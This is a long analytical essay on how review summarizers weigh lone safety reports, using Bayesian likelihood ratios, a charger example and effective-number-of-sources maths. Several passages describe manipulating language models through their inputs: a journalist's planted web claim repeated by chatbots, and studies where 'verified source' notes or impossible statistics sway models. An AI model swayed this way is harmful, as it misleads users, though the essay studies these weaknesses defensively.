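Some evidence on lone reports comes from public health. Between July 2012 and March 2013, New York City's health department searched restaurant reviews on Yelp for signs of food poisoning, as Harrison, Jorder and colleagues describe in *Using Online Reviews by Restaurant Patrons to Identify Unreported Cases* (2014). Software screened about 294,000 reviews and flagged 893. An epidemiologist read those and judged that 499 described a plausible foodborne illness. The other 394 were false alarms, including reviews by people who wrote that they had *not* been sick. (Pasola's 102 mentions call for the same caution. If 44% of them were false alarms too, that would leave 57.)

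Of the plausible reports, 468 were recent or undated, just 0.16% of all the reviews and far too few to form a theme. Only 15 of them had also reached the city's complaints service. The department set aside most reports in which only one person had fallen ill, tried to contact the remaining 129 reviewers, and interviewed 27, each about a different restaurant. Three of the interviews revealed outbreaks the department hadn't known about, with 16 people ill in total. Inspectors found several food-handling violations at each of the three restaurants, though nobody identified the germs responsible.

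So one person's account led the department to each outbreak. Three out of 27 is a success rate of 11%, compared with about 1% for the roughly 3,000 food poisoning complaints that the city's service receives each year. The comparison is biased toward the reviews because the department had already screened them for the most promising cases. The other 24 reviewers were not necessarily wrong, since a real illness can fail to meet the criteria for an outbreak.

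In *Identifying leading indicators of product recalls from online reviews*, Bhat and Culotta (2017) trained a program on 2,010 complaints to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, then ran it on Amazon reviews to find warnings about dangerous baby products. For 45% of the recalled products they studied, the program found a review, posted before the recall, that reported a hazard. Many products had only one or two such reviews. The recalled products still had good ratings, averaging 3.8 stars against 4.1 for the rest, and nearly half of their reviews gave five stars. Bhat and Culotta suggest that a defect may affect only a few units or appear only when people use the product in a certain way.

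One of their examples closely resembles the charger. A buyer of an adaptor that attaches a car seat to a stroller found it wobbly enough to seem dangerous, and wondered whether only that unit was faulty, because "everyone else seems to have great reviews". The adaptors, which could crack and break during use, were recalled 400 days later.

Summaries should not include every report of danger. The program flagged 2.8% of the reviews of recalled products, but also 1.2% of the reviews of products that had not been recalled. At that rate, a product with 200 reviews and no recall would have two or three flagged reviews on average. Some of those products may have been dangerous anyway, and baby products probably attract more safety complaints than most goods. Other flags were wrong, for instance when a reviewer described the hazards of a rival product. A summarizer that repeated every flagged report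 would put warnings on a large share of ordinary products, and shoppers would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

### Probability times harm

Whether to mention a report should depend on both the probability $p$ that it is true and the harm $h$ that a reader could avoid by knowing about it. The value of mentioning it is roughly $p \times h$.

Here $h$ is an average over readers, so it depends on how common the problem is as well as how bad it is. Suppose a dirty kitchen gives 2% of a hotel's guests a serious illness, and a typical guest would pay £2,000 to avoid one. Then $h$ is £40. If the reports of illness have an even chance of being true, mentioning them is worth £20 per reader. Suppose the lifts are certainly slow, and a typical guest would pay £5 to avoid slow lifts. Mentioning the lifts is then worth £5 per reader, even if a hundred guests complain about them and only two complain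 about the food. These figures are invented, but mentioning the illness would still be worth more than mentioning the lifts if they changed by a large amount.

Warnings can also be false, and false warnings have a cost $c$. Readers pass over a good hotel, and the hotel loses their business. It makes sense to include a warning when

$$p \times h > (1-p) \times c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p > \frac{c}{c+h}.$$

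If a false warning costs each reader £10 and the avoidable harm is £40, the hotel's reports are worth including when the probability that they are true is above 10/50, or 20%. If the avoidable harm were £490, the threshold would fall to 2%. A report can therefore be worth mentioning even when it is probably false, provided that the summary presents it as a report and not as a fact. For the charger, the summary that attributes the hot plug to one reviewer is better than the one that states it outright, unless the evidence is very strong.

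Counts still matter under this principle. More reports from independent people make a problem more likely to be real, which raises $p$, and suggest that it strikes more often, which raises $h$. But a report's importance doesn't depend only on how many people make it. The other reviewers' silence should lower $p$ for the charger by an amount that depends on how many of them are independent.

*A semiautomated risk assessment method for consumer products* (2024) describes a method that searches Amazon reviews for words that indicate hazards, weights each type of hazard by severity, and estimates the likelihood of harm using a product's total reviews as a stand-in for its sales. That likelihood reflects how often a hazard causes harm, but a summarizer handling a lone report also has to assess whether the hazard exists.

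Drug safety offers a longer-established model. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which looks for unknown side effects in reports from around the world, describes a safety signal in *What is a signal?* as a hypothesis that justifies further assessment. A signal is typically based on more than one report. But the FDA, the American drug regulator, says in its guidance *Good Pharmacovigilance Practices and Pharmacoepidemiologic Assessment* (2005) that one well-documented case can be enough, particularly if the problem returned when the patient took the drug again or almost never occurs without the drug.

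But a signal about a drug goes first to experts who can investigate it, whereas a review summary goes straight to shoppers. A platform could reasonably use two thresholds for $p$, a quite low one for passing a worrying report to its own safety staff and a higher one for putting the report in the summary. A false alarm sent to staff takes up only some of their time, though that time is not trivial. New York's project needed programmers, interviewers, inspectors and an epidemiologist who read about 23 reviews a week, and it found three outbreaks in nine months.

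### The sellers' complaint

Amazon's sellers have complained of the opposite problem, that summaries make too much of a few negative reviews. Bloomberg's reporters checked dozens of summaries about four months after Amazon launched them, and The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) carries their findings. Four of the products they examined show how erratic the early summaries were:

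| Product | Complaint | Customers who made it | Total ratings | Share | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis balls | Smell | 7 | Over 4,300 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Mason jars | Rusting lids | 16 | Over 3,000 | 0.5% | Yes |
| Board game | Hard to use | 4 | Over 500 | 0.8% | Yes |
| Backpack | Cheap straps | Over 900 | 21,315 | 4% | No |

Many ratings have no text, so the shares of written reviews must be higher than these. Even so, it is hard to find a principle that justifies leaving out a complaint from over 900 people while including one from seven. For the board game, the complaint took up about a third of the summary. These results also cast doubt on the idea that Amazon's system strictly counted mentions, at least in its first months.

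Amazon told Bloomberg that it had heard very few concerns and that the summaries were increasing sales for sellers. Jon Elder, a consultant to sellers, conceded that the financial damage is hard to measure. Sellers have an obvious interest in hiding criticism, but several of their complaints are fair, and accepting those complaints doesn't require giving up the case for mentioning the hot plug.

How much space a complaint deserves in a summary depends partly on what kind of claim it makes. Whether a board game is easy to use is largely a matter of opinion, so the space given to that complaint should depend on how many people share it. Four customers out of more than 500 don't justify a third of the text. The smell of the tennis balls is closer to a fact, but a buyer who isn't warned about it suffers very little. Rusting lids are a fact that matters to someone storing food, and 16 people reported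 them, so the sellers have less reason to object to that summary. Of the four complaints, the one about the backpack's straps most deserved to be included.

It also matters whether other customers would have noticed the problem. In Morton's *Amazon AI Reviews Promised Better Buyer Experience, Sellers Say It Hurts Business*, the seller of a cosmetic bag rated 4.7 by about 1,000 customers complains that Amazon's summary marked its "fabric" as 100% negative. The bag is made entirely of fabric, so every buyer has seen and touched it, and according to the seller hundreds of them praised it. A few complaints about the fabric should carry little weight against that praise. A report of an overheating plug is different if the fault affects one unit in several hundred, because most buyers would never encounter it.

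A true report can become misleading as it ages. The summary for Seller_fvJ1D7zFUvfBV's product quoted an old, harsh review. The seller might have a point if the product had changed since then, but the seller's post doesn't mention any change. Instead, the seller argues that the AI feature makes the product's normal makeup look like a defect. Tripadvisor's 12-month window deals with stale complaints, but it also discards old warnings about rare faults that nobody has fixed. A summarizer would do better to check whether the product or hotel has changed since the report.

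Much of the sellers' anger is about wording. Elder objected to summaries that present a handful of negative reviews "like it's a consistent theme", and "some customers" can mean four people or 900. Shoppers could find the numbers for the tennis balls only by clicking a button marked "smell". "Seven customers mention a smell" would be hard for the seller to dispute. Vague criticism is worse than a vague count. Another seller's product had 1,400 ratings of four or five stars, but shoppers read in its summary that some customers found it "of poor quality". They can't check that or take any precaution against it, whereas a buyer who reads "the plug became dangerously hot" at least knows what to watch for.

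New products need particular care. *Urgent Need to Reevaluate AI Review Aggregation in "Customers Say" Section*, a post on Amazon's seller forum, points out that one or two negative comments can overshadow everything else when a product has only a handful of reviews. Frequency weighting causes this problem. One complaint among five reviews makes up 20% of them, but it is no better as evidence than one complaint among 200, except that the extra reviews help establish how common the fault is.

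None of this protects a seller from someone who invents a serious fault. Anyone can write that a charger caught fire, and a more frightening story makes $h$ larger. If a summarizer let severity make up for a lack of evidence, the most alarming lies would get the most prominent place. The Consumer Product Safety Commission faces the same risk on its public complaints website. According to Bhat and Culotta, it requires photographs and details of both the product and the person complaining, and it sends each valid report to the manufacturer for comment before publication. These steps delay publication. In Bhat and Culotta's data, the median complaint took 30 days to appear, while Amazon published reviews immediately.

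## What makes one claim better evidenced than another

The safeguard against invented scare stories has to be $p$, the probability that a report is true, and $p$ should depend on the evidence. The standard measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

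Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. Evidence with a ratio of exactly 1, however vivid, doesn't help decide whether the claim is true, because it would turn up just as often if the claim were false.

For the charger, imagine 10,000 reviews of a model with a heat fault and 10,000 reviews of a sound model, all by unconnected buyers. With invented numbers, they might divide like this:

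| What the review contains | Faulty model | Sound model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hot plug, with photographs and a thermometer reading | 50 | 2 | 25 |
| A hot plug, with no proof | 50 | 8 | 6.25 |
| No mention of heat | 9,900 | 9,990 | 0.99 |

The sound model still attracts a few reports, from buyers with a bad wall socket, a misread thermometer or a grudge.

To get $p$ from the ratio, we multiply the ratio by the claim's prior odds. If one charger model in 100 has a heat fault, the odds start at 1 to 99. The documented report raises them to 25 to 99, a probability of about 20%. Each buyer who doesn't mention heat then lowers the odds by about 1%. Together, the 79 buyers halve the odds, bringing $p$ to about 11%.

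On these numbers the charger is probably fine, but the report may still belong in the summary. If a false warning costs each reader £1 and the avoidable harm averages £49, the report is worth mentioning when the chance that it is true exceeds 2%. An 11% chance is above that threshold but far too low to state as fact that the charger overheats.

### What raises the ratio, and what it costs to fake

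Evidence that is easy to fake is weaker because it appears more often when the claim is false. Each feature that makes a review believable therefore counts for less when it is easy to imitate.

First-hand experience matters because a buyer who held the plug could notice the heat, while someone passing on a friend's story may have garbled it. But a language model can write "I touched it and burned my thumb" as easily as a person can. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked people to tell real product reviews from model-written ones, and participants were right 50.8% of the time. If their errors were evenly split, a verdict of "real" has a likelihood ratio of 50.8/49.2, or 1.03. Language models did no better as judges and tended to accept reviews as real. People were suspicious of praise but more easily fooled by fake negative reviews.

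Specific detail helps for a reason that a little algebra makes clear. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, work out how a perfectly rational reader would update on a source's answer. Written as a likelihood ratio, their result is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{r}{(1-r)\,\nu}$$

where $r$ is the chance that the source is right and $\nu$ is the chance that the source, when wrong, would make this particular mistake. Suppose a buyer is right 80% of the time, and a mistaken buyer might have complained about any of 20 things with equal probability. Then $\nu$ is 0.05 and the ratio is 80. A rival who wants to sink the product will pick the most frightening fault every time, so $\nu$ is 1 and the ratio drops to 4, even if we generously keep $r$ at 80%. Detail is good evidence against honest error and poor evidence against lying.

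Specific details guard against lies better when someone can check them. A reviewer who invents a batch number risks being caught if the manufacturer looks it up. But that risk is small for an anonymous reviewer, and a language model can easily generate a plausible batch number.

Photographs have become easier to forge. Most of the recent evidence for this comes from refund fraud, in which a buyer sends a shop a picture of damage that never happened. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used for Fraudulent Refunds and Review Manipulation in Chinese E-Commerce* (2025) describes buyers in China doing this with AI images, and some sellers using them to suppress negative reviews. The entry is a short AI-written summary with no figures, so it shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Practical Ecommerce lists cracks, stains, mold, leaks and missing parts among the defects that fraudsters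 can now generate, and a scorched plug is presumably no harder to fake. In April 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked companies and the public about fraud in product recalls. It named AI-generated submissions as a key concern, according to the law firm Foley's *When Recalls Go Rogue*.

A photograph can regain some of its value as evidence if someone follows it up. Digiday describes a company that asked a customer for a video of the damage. The customer replied that the box had glass in it and they had thrown it away. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) suggests that insurers ask for pictures from several angles with an object for scale, the original image files, or a live video call in which the adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. A platform could ask for the same kinds of proof when someone files a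 serious safety report.

A record of past accuracy is stronger evidence than anything in the review itself. In a dispute with two possible answers, a source that is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, and one that is right half the time has a ratio of 1. A record also takes time to build, though a patient fraudster can write honest reviews for a year before posting the false one. But review sites seldom find out whether a reviewer's earlier complaints were true, so a long history mostly shows that the account is active.

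A "verified purchase" badge shows that the platform recorded a sale but doesn't confirm that the plug got hot, and a rival can earn the badge by buying one charger. Still, the badge seems to deter some abuse. In *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) studied 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site for reviews of businesses. They compared reviews linked to a confirmed transaction with unverified ones just before and after OpenAI cut prices or released models. In the week after these events, unverified reviews became more negative relative to verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models, rather than price cuts, drove the change.

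Lerman and colleagues think firms were using AI to attack competitors, which is plausible but not certain. The effect was modest, and Trustpilot's filters may have removed more of the fake praise than the fake criticism before anyone could study it. Unhappy customers may also have used the new models to write genuine complaints, which would look the same in the data.

The last feature, lack of motive, is almost impossible to see in a text. A reviewer can reveal a motive, for instance by recommending another brand in every paragraph, but a competent liar avoids this and may add some praise to seem fair.

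First-hand tone, detail and apparent neutrality all depend on wording, and convincing wording now takes almost no effort to produce. Purchases, account histories and original image files still take money or effort to fake, but they are in the platform's records, and a summarizer that is given only the reviews has no access to them.

### Four hard cases

If rivals post fabricated reviews of the charger with convincing photographs 20 times in every 10,000 reviews, whether or not the product is faulty, documented reports appear 70 times for the faulty model and 22 times for the sound one. The ratio falls from 25 to 3.2. After the 79 silent buyers, $p$ is about 1.5%, which is below the 2% threshold. An honest buyer with a real photograph loses most of their credibility because other people forge theirs. In this example, the buyer would have done better to post no photograph, because all the forgers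 attach one. Forgers copy whatever a platform rewards, so a fixed rule such as "believe reviews with photographs" will stop working once they learn of it.

A single false claim can spread if nothing contradicts it. In early 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, with himself first. He based the ranking on a made-up championship in South Dakota. He told Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wanted to see whether manipulating AI tools was really that easy. Within 24 hours, Futurism reports, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled. Germain had picked a subject that nobody else had written about, so no other source contradicted him. A false claim about a rare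 product fault could spread the same way, because other reviewers have usually written nothing about it.

The opposite problem is a true report with no proof. A buyer writes "the plug got so hot I threw it away" and posts nothing else. This report has a ratio of 6.25 in the table, which leaves $p$ at about 3% after the silent buyers, low but still above the threshold. The Yelp reviews that led New York's health department to three outbreaks were mostly of this kind, with people describing an illness and where they had eaten. A rule that discards unproven reports would have excluded those reviews, and would favour reviewers who own measuring equipment such as a thermometer. Debevoise similarly warns insurers not to wrongly deny legitimate claims when looking for fakes. Unproven reports can also add up, and three from unconnected buyers have a combined ratio of about 240.

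Sometimes the evidence is genuine but supports a different claim. If the buyer's photographs show the charger under a pillow or plugged into a scorched extension lead, they are strong evidence that the plug was hot but weak evidence that the charger is faulty, because a sound charger might also get hot in those conditions. The FDA's test for side effects is whether the problem returns when the patient takes the drug again. The buyer can do something similar by trying the charger in another socket, and another charger in the same socket. A summarizer can look for a check like that in the review. It should also keep the circumstances, since "one buyer's plug overheated under a pillow" and "one buyer's plug overheated" will lead readers to different conclusions.

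Finally, an expert may assert something without data: "I'm an electrician, and this charger is dangerous." If the author really is an electrician and has opened the charger, the review might deserve a high ratio. But anyone can claim to be an electrician, and the rest of the review gives readers nothing to check, so a summarizer should treat it much like any other unproven report. If the electrician wrote that the insulation is too thin at a particular point, the manufacturer and other electricians could test the claim.

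### What models find convincing

Language models don't calculate these ratios when they read reviews. To find out what does influence them, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models a disputed question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one web passage on each side. They recorded which side the model's answer supported, then edited the passages and repeated the test. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective had no effect or made a passage slightly less convincing. A passage became considerably more convincing when they added a line at the top saying it was about the question.

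By the standard of likelihood ratios, the models were not obviously wrong to ignore the references, since they could not look them up and anyone can type one. Rewarding the extra line is harder to defend, because a writer can add it just as easily to a false passage as to a true one. The tested models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now obsolete. In work from the same period, *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that extra detail did less to persuade models than several paraphrases of the same statement.

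Newer models respond much more to the appearance of rigour. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimate a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the key condition, one source disagrees with the other three. The dissenter had little influence when it gave only a number, a lot when it described a sensible method, and more when it also gave statistics. But impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In one version, the dissenter reported a sample of 2,400 with a margin of error that would have required a sample of millions.

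The models could detect that flaw. Claude Opus 4.5 identified it every time when it reviewed the claim alone. In the chat, it questioned the figure in its written reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in about two thirds of those it endorsed the dissenter anyway. Kawada and Kellis found a similar gap on logic problems, where the models they tested adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

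This is worrying for the charger, because a reviewer who writes like an engineer would probably sway such a model even with absurd numbers, such as a reading of 400°C beside a photograph of an undamaged plastic plug. Telling a model to be careful doesn't reliably help. Pradhan and Goley found that instructions to check the statistics also made models distrust valid ones, which they call blanket scepticism. GPT-5.4 did a little better than that in their results. On a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means adopting the dissenter's figure, a checklist of the exact errors lowered its reliance on impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26, and on valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54. But whoever writes the instructions for a review summarizer won't know the errors in advance.

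A claim to authority can sway a model even with no argument behind it. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions, then added a note reading "According to the verified source, the answer is [X]", where X was a wrong answer. In seven of the eight, the note overturned between 44.7% (GPT-5.4) and 87.5% (Grok-4.20) of the answers that the model had previously got right. The rate for Gemini-3.1-Pro was only 0.6%, so the weakness is not inevitable. Kumar and Chopra also varied the wording for the five open models, and found that a hedged suggestion had the least effect and "verified source" the most.

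Models may have reasons to favour some kinds of source over others, the subject of *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), but the verified-source note didn't name a source. It also overrode knowledge the models already had. A summarizer has no such knowledge about an individual charger, so it may well be easier to sway. Users' claims of expertise had much less effect on some models. When the user claimed to be "a domain expert" and gave the same wrong answer, GPT-5.4's error rate fell by 3 percentage points, while the verified-source note raised it by 34.5. Reviews usually reach a summarizer as source material, so a model's resistance to pushy users is little reassurance that it will resist misleading reviews.

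Kawada and Kellis found a subtler version of the effect with arithmetic problems. Nine models were all more likely to adopt a wrong answer when a user wrote "my calculator showed" it than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is" it, with a median difference of about 18 percentage points. It is sensible to trust an instrument over a hunch if the instrument exists, but the model has only the user's word that it does. An honest user and a liar can write the same sentence, so the model can't tell them apart by reading it, and the liar gets the same extra credibility. Kawada and Kellis conclude that a system has to authenticate a message's origin outside the text, for instance with a cryptographic tag that the writer cannot produce.

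Models do not always make good use of harder evidence either. In October 2026, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, published a test of 13 models on 500 invented disputes. In one part, two sources disagreed. One had been right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the two records and measured how far the model's choices moved. With everything else equal, the choice should follow the better record every time. Most of the stronger models could name the more reliable source almost without fail when asked, but they differed enormously in whether they acted on it:

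| Model | Change in choices when the records are swapped, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 |

Zhang and colleagues also varied the quality of the evidence. Each photograph, log, document or recording identified its subject either fully or only partly. For example, a photograph of a plug might or might not show the serial number. This difference changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 5 points, and no model's choices changed by more than about 15. The test described the photographs in words, which is also the only way a text-only summarizer can receive them.

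### What the text alone can establish

A summarizer given only the text of the reviews can identify what a reviewer claims to have seen and check whether the numbers are possible. It can also separate an observation ("the plug was hot") from a diagnosis ("the wiring is bad") and check whether other reviews contradict either. Pradhan and Goley's results suggest that a model may need to make these checks in a separate step, one review at a time.

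The model cannot establish that the photographs are genuine, or even that the reviewer attached any, unless the pipeline passes that information on. It also cannot tell whether the reviewer owns the charger or works for a competitor. The words "verified purchase" in the body of a review are only something the reviewer typed. The platform's own badge is better evidence, but only if it reaches the model through a channel that reviewers cannot write to.

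With so much unknown, the summary's wording should reflect the uncertainty. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt instructing a model to attribute information to its documents and to avoid definitive claims unless several documents clearly and consistently support them. That instruction works well for the lone report, which would become something like "one reviewer reports a dangerously hot plug". But if the 120 near-identical reviews all call the charger very safe, the same instruction might allow the model to state their claim as fact.

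At a probability of 11%, a summarizer that wrote "the charger overheats" would be wrong about nine times in ten. "One reviewer documents a dangerously hot plug" is much safer, because it remains true if the cause was a bad socket or heat trapped by a pillow. But if the pictures are forged, "documents" is slightly too strong, since a person can only document something that happened. "One reviewer reports a dangerously hot plug and describes a thermometer reading" is true even then, and a platform that can confirm the attachments can add that the reviewer posted photographs. A forged report can still reduce the seller's sales, but the summary doesn't present the claim as fact, and readers can see that it rests on one person's word.

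## When many voices count as one

The estimate of an 11% chance that the charger is faulty is based on the 79 unconnected buyers and excludes the other 120 reviewers. Counting each of those 120 as one more buyer who noticed no heat would have lowered the estimate to about 4%. The justification for leaving out most of the reviews is that the 120 do not appear to be independent.

### What independence means

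Two reports are *independent* if, given the facts, one does not depend on the other. *Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) turns this into a test. Two people's beliefs in a claim are independent if learning that one person holds the belief does not change the chance that the other does, both when we assume the claim is true and when we assume it is false.

The test has to hold the truth of the claim constant because reliable people often agree without any contact. Two students who each answer five out of six yes-or-no questions correctly will give the same answer at least two-thirds of the time, because both are usually right. Such agreement is harmless, but agreement that would occur even if the claim were false is worrying.

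Agreement between independent people is strong evidence because, to be wrong, they would all have to make the same mistake by coincidence. In Barnett's example, a student, Beth, who is right five times in six, answers a logic question. If both possible answers seemed equally likely beforehand, hers is now 83% likely to be correct. Chad is equally reliable and reaches the same answer separately. The chance that both are right is 25/36 and that both are wrong is 1/36, so the probability rises to 25/26, or 96%. Each further independent student who agrees multiplies the odds by five, so ten such students in total would turn even odds into almost ten million to one. But if Chad, or even the whole class, blindly copied Beth, the probability would stay at 83%.

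People's opinions can also be dependent even if they have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, a method that is right 90% of the time and that none of them misapplies. If they all judge a bird to be male, the probability that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had looked. The other opinions add evidence only if an observer who knew the first could not have predicted them.

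This affects the 79 honest buyers too. If the plug overheats only when it charges a laptop, and all 79 charge phones, their silence counts for much less than 79 separate tests. The same is true if the fault is confined to one production batch and all 79 bought from another.

Some kinds of dependence make agreement more valuable. The charger's seller and a rival manufacturer usually have opposing interests, so if both say that the plug runs hot, their agreement is more convincing than that of two strangers. Barnett's extreme case is a pair of people who are each right five times in six but never make the same mistake, so whenever they agree, they must be right.

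### The effective number of sources

Most real crowds lie somewhere between full independence and pure copying. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the *effective number of sources*:

$$n = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

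Here $k$ is the number of reports and $r$ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

The formula comes from asking how far averaging reduces error. Suppose $k$ people estimate the plug's temperature, and the error of each estimate has variance $v$. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $k^2$. There are $k$ variances of size $v$ and $k(k-1)$ covariances of size $rv$, so the average has variance

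$$\frac{kv + k(k-1)rv}{k^2} = \frac{v}{k}\,[1+(k-1)r].$$

The average of $n$ independent estimates would have variance $v/n$. Setting the two variances equal gives the formula, which *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) credits to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling.

For 120 reports, the result falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation of errors | 120 reports are worth | Limit, however many reports arrive |
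|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | None |
| 0.01 | 55 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 9.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.1, an organiser who increased the campaign from 120 reviews to 12,000 would raise its weight only from 9.3 to just under 10. As Clemen and Winkler put it, the value of each additional source "can decrease very rapidly". A smaller group can therefore outweigh a larger one. Even if the 79 buyers' errors had a correlation of 0.02, their reports would be worth about 31 independent ones, more than three times as much as 120 reports with a correlation of 0.1.

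The formula is exact only for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed, with equal variances and equal pairwise correlations. Reviews are closer to yes-or-no reports. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out the exact answer for such reports when each is right 65% of the time and three from one source agree. At correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the three are equivalent to 3, 1.70, 1.27 and 1 independent reports. The formula gives 3, 1.88, 1.36 and 1, which is close but slightly too high at the two intermediate correlations.

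Finding $r$ is much harder than using it, because nobody can tell how correlated the errors in 120 reviews are just by reading them. Estimating $r$ requires some knowledge of how the reviews came to be written.

### Epistemic Sybils

In computing, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara extends the idea from identities to evidence. An *epistemic Sybil* is a report that adds no information about the question, given the reports already counted. In symbols,

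$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0,$$

where $\Theta$ is the fact in question, $R$ is the set of reports already counted and $Z$ is the new report. The quantity $I$ measures how much learning $Z$ would reduce the remaining uncertainty about $\Theta$.

By this definition, a report can be a Sybil even if its author is a real, honest person using their own words. Retelling a neighbour's story about the charger adds no information if the neighbour's own review is already counted. If 120 people post versions of a text that one real user wrote, only the first may add information. If nobody involved ever used the charger, even the first is no evidence of how hot it gets.

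Multiple reports from one source can still be useful, because each may recover something the others missed. Suppose the reviewer's photograph of the thermometer is blurry and several people try to read it. The thermometer is typically off by 5 degrees, and each person typically misreads the display by another 5. One reading has a combined error of about 7.1 degrees. The average of four readings has an error of about 5.6, because the misreadings partly cancel. Averaging a thousand readings would reduce the error to about 5, but no further, because they all share the thermometer's error. The errors in any two readings have a correlation of 0.5, so four readings are about as accurate as 1.6 independent thermometers with one reader each, and a thousand are about as accurate as just under two.

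A rule that counts each source once therefore throws away some evidence. In Shao and colleagues' example, three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 would lose about 40% of their weight. But when the source is a campaign with 120 accounts, the rule is still much safer than counting every report in full.

Bara measured how badly full counting can fail. A small language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue. Bara pooled the estimates as if they were independent and calculated a range that should have contained the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo, because the range kept shrinking while the pooled estimate hardly became more accurate. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the range contained the true revenue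 93% of the time.

This happened partly because the model repeated its own mistakes. Its misreadings of a single memo had a correlation of about 0.72. Combined with the memo's own error, which affects every reading, this makes 32 readings worth about 1.2 independent ones. The test used one small model and artificial memos, so the exact figure won't carry over to reviews, but many reviews from one language model could share errors in the same way.

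A model can't tell from the text of two matching reports whether they are independent or one copied the other. Suppose each source is right 70% of the time and the claim starts at even odds. If one report copied the other, the claim is 70% likely to be true. If they are independent, it is 84.5% likely. Because the text is the same in both cases, any rule that uses only the text must give the same estimate for both, so it will be off by at least seven percentage points in one of them.

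Similar wording can point to a common origin, but it is a weak clue when someone is trying to hide that origin. Bara used a program to estimate the number of sources behind four reports from how similar their explanations were. Changing only the wording changed the estimate by 1.4 sources on average, while changing the true number of sources from one to four changed it by 0.04. Bara replaced the explanations with prepared templates to make the test as hard as possible, so the result shows that the method can fail completely but doesn't show how often it fails on ordinary text. In the charger example, the reviews' near-identical wording and their appearance within a single week make a campaign likely. But honest buyers can borrow the same phrases from a product page, and a campaigner can use a language model to write 120 quite different reviews.

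These cases differ in their *provenance*, the record of where a report came from and which other reports share its origin. Good provenance can show that two reviews came from one account or one template, but it can't rule out every hidden common cause, and people who want to look independent have a reason to falsify it.

### The charger with and without the campaign

Whether the 120 are independent can change what a sensible buyer does. Consider slightly different invented figures for the charger. Suppose 2% of charger designs have a heat defect, and the documented report is 20 times as likely if this design is defective as if it isn't. Each genuine review that doesn't mention overheating multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.99, which would be right if one in 100 buyers of a defective design got a hot plug and said so.

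As in the earlier calculation, the documented report raises the odds, here from 2 to 98 (0.0204) to 0.408, and the silent reviews lower them:

| | All 199 others are genuine | The 120 never used the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Odds after the documented report | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Effect of silence | 0.99¹⁹⁹ = 0.135 | 0.99⁷⁹ = 0.452 |
| Final odds | 0.055 | 0.185 |
| Probability of a defect | 5.2% | 15.6% |
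| Expected loss | £2.60 | £7.80 |

For the expected loss, suppose that a defective design fails in 1% of units and that each failure costs the owner £5,000, perhaps through a small fire. A buyer of a defective design then loses £50 on average, and the last row is that £50 multiplied by the probability of a defect. If a rival charger is safe and costs £5 more, it is worth buying only when the probability is above 10%. So the rival is worth the extra £5 only if the 120 are not real customers, even though none of them mentioned heat.

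The rival is justified if the chance of a campaign is above 43%. At an even chance, the probability of a defect is about 10.7%, just above the threshold. The rival can still be justified if the 120 carry some information. With a correlation of 0.1, they would count as roughly nine silent buyers, and the probability of a defect would be about 14%, close to the figure for people who never used the charger.

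It does matter whether the people who posted in the campaign owned the product. Suppose the 120 are real customers who posted the seller's text in return for a discount. If half of those with a hot plug would have posted it anyway, each review that doesn't mention a hot plug multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.995 instead of 0.99. The probability of a defect is then 9.2% and the expected loss is £4.60, slightly too little to justify buying the rival.

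The result also depends on how often people complain. If only half the buyers with a hot plug mention it, each review that doesn't mention heat is weaker evidence against the fault. The probability becomes 13% with 199 genuine reviews and 22% with 79, and the rival is worth buying in both cases. A summarizer can't measure this reporting rate directly, though a platform might estimate it from past recalls.

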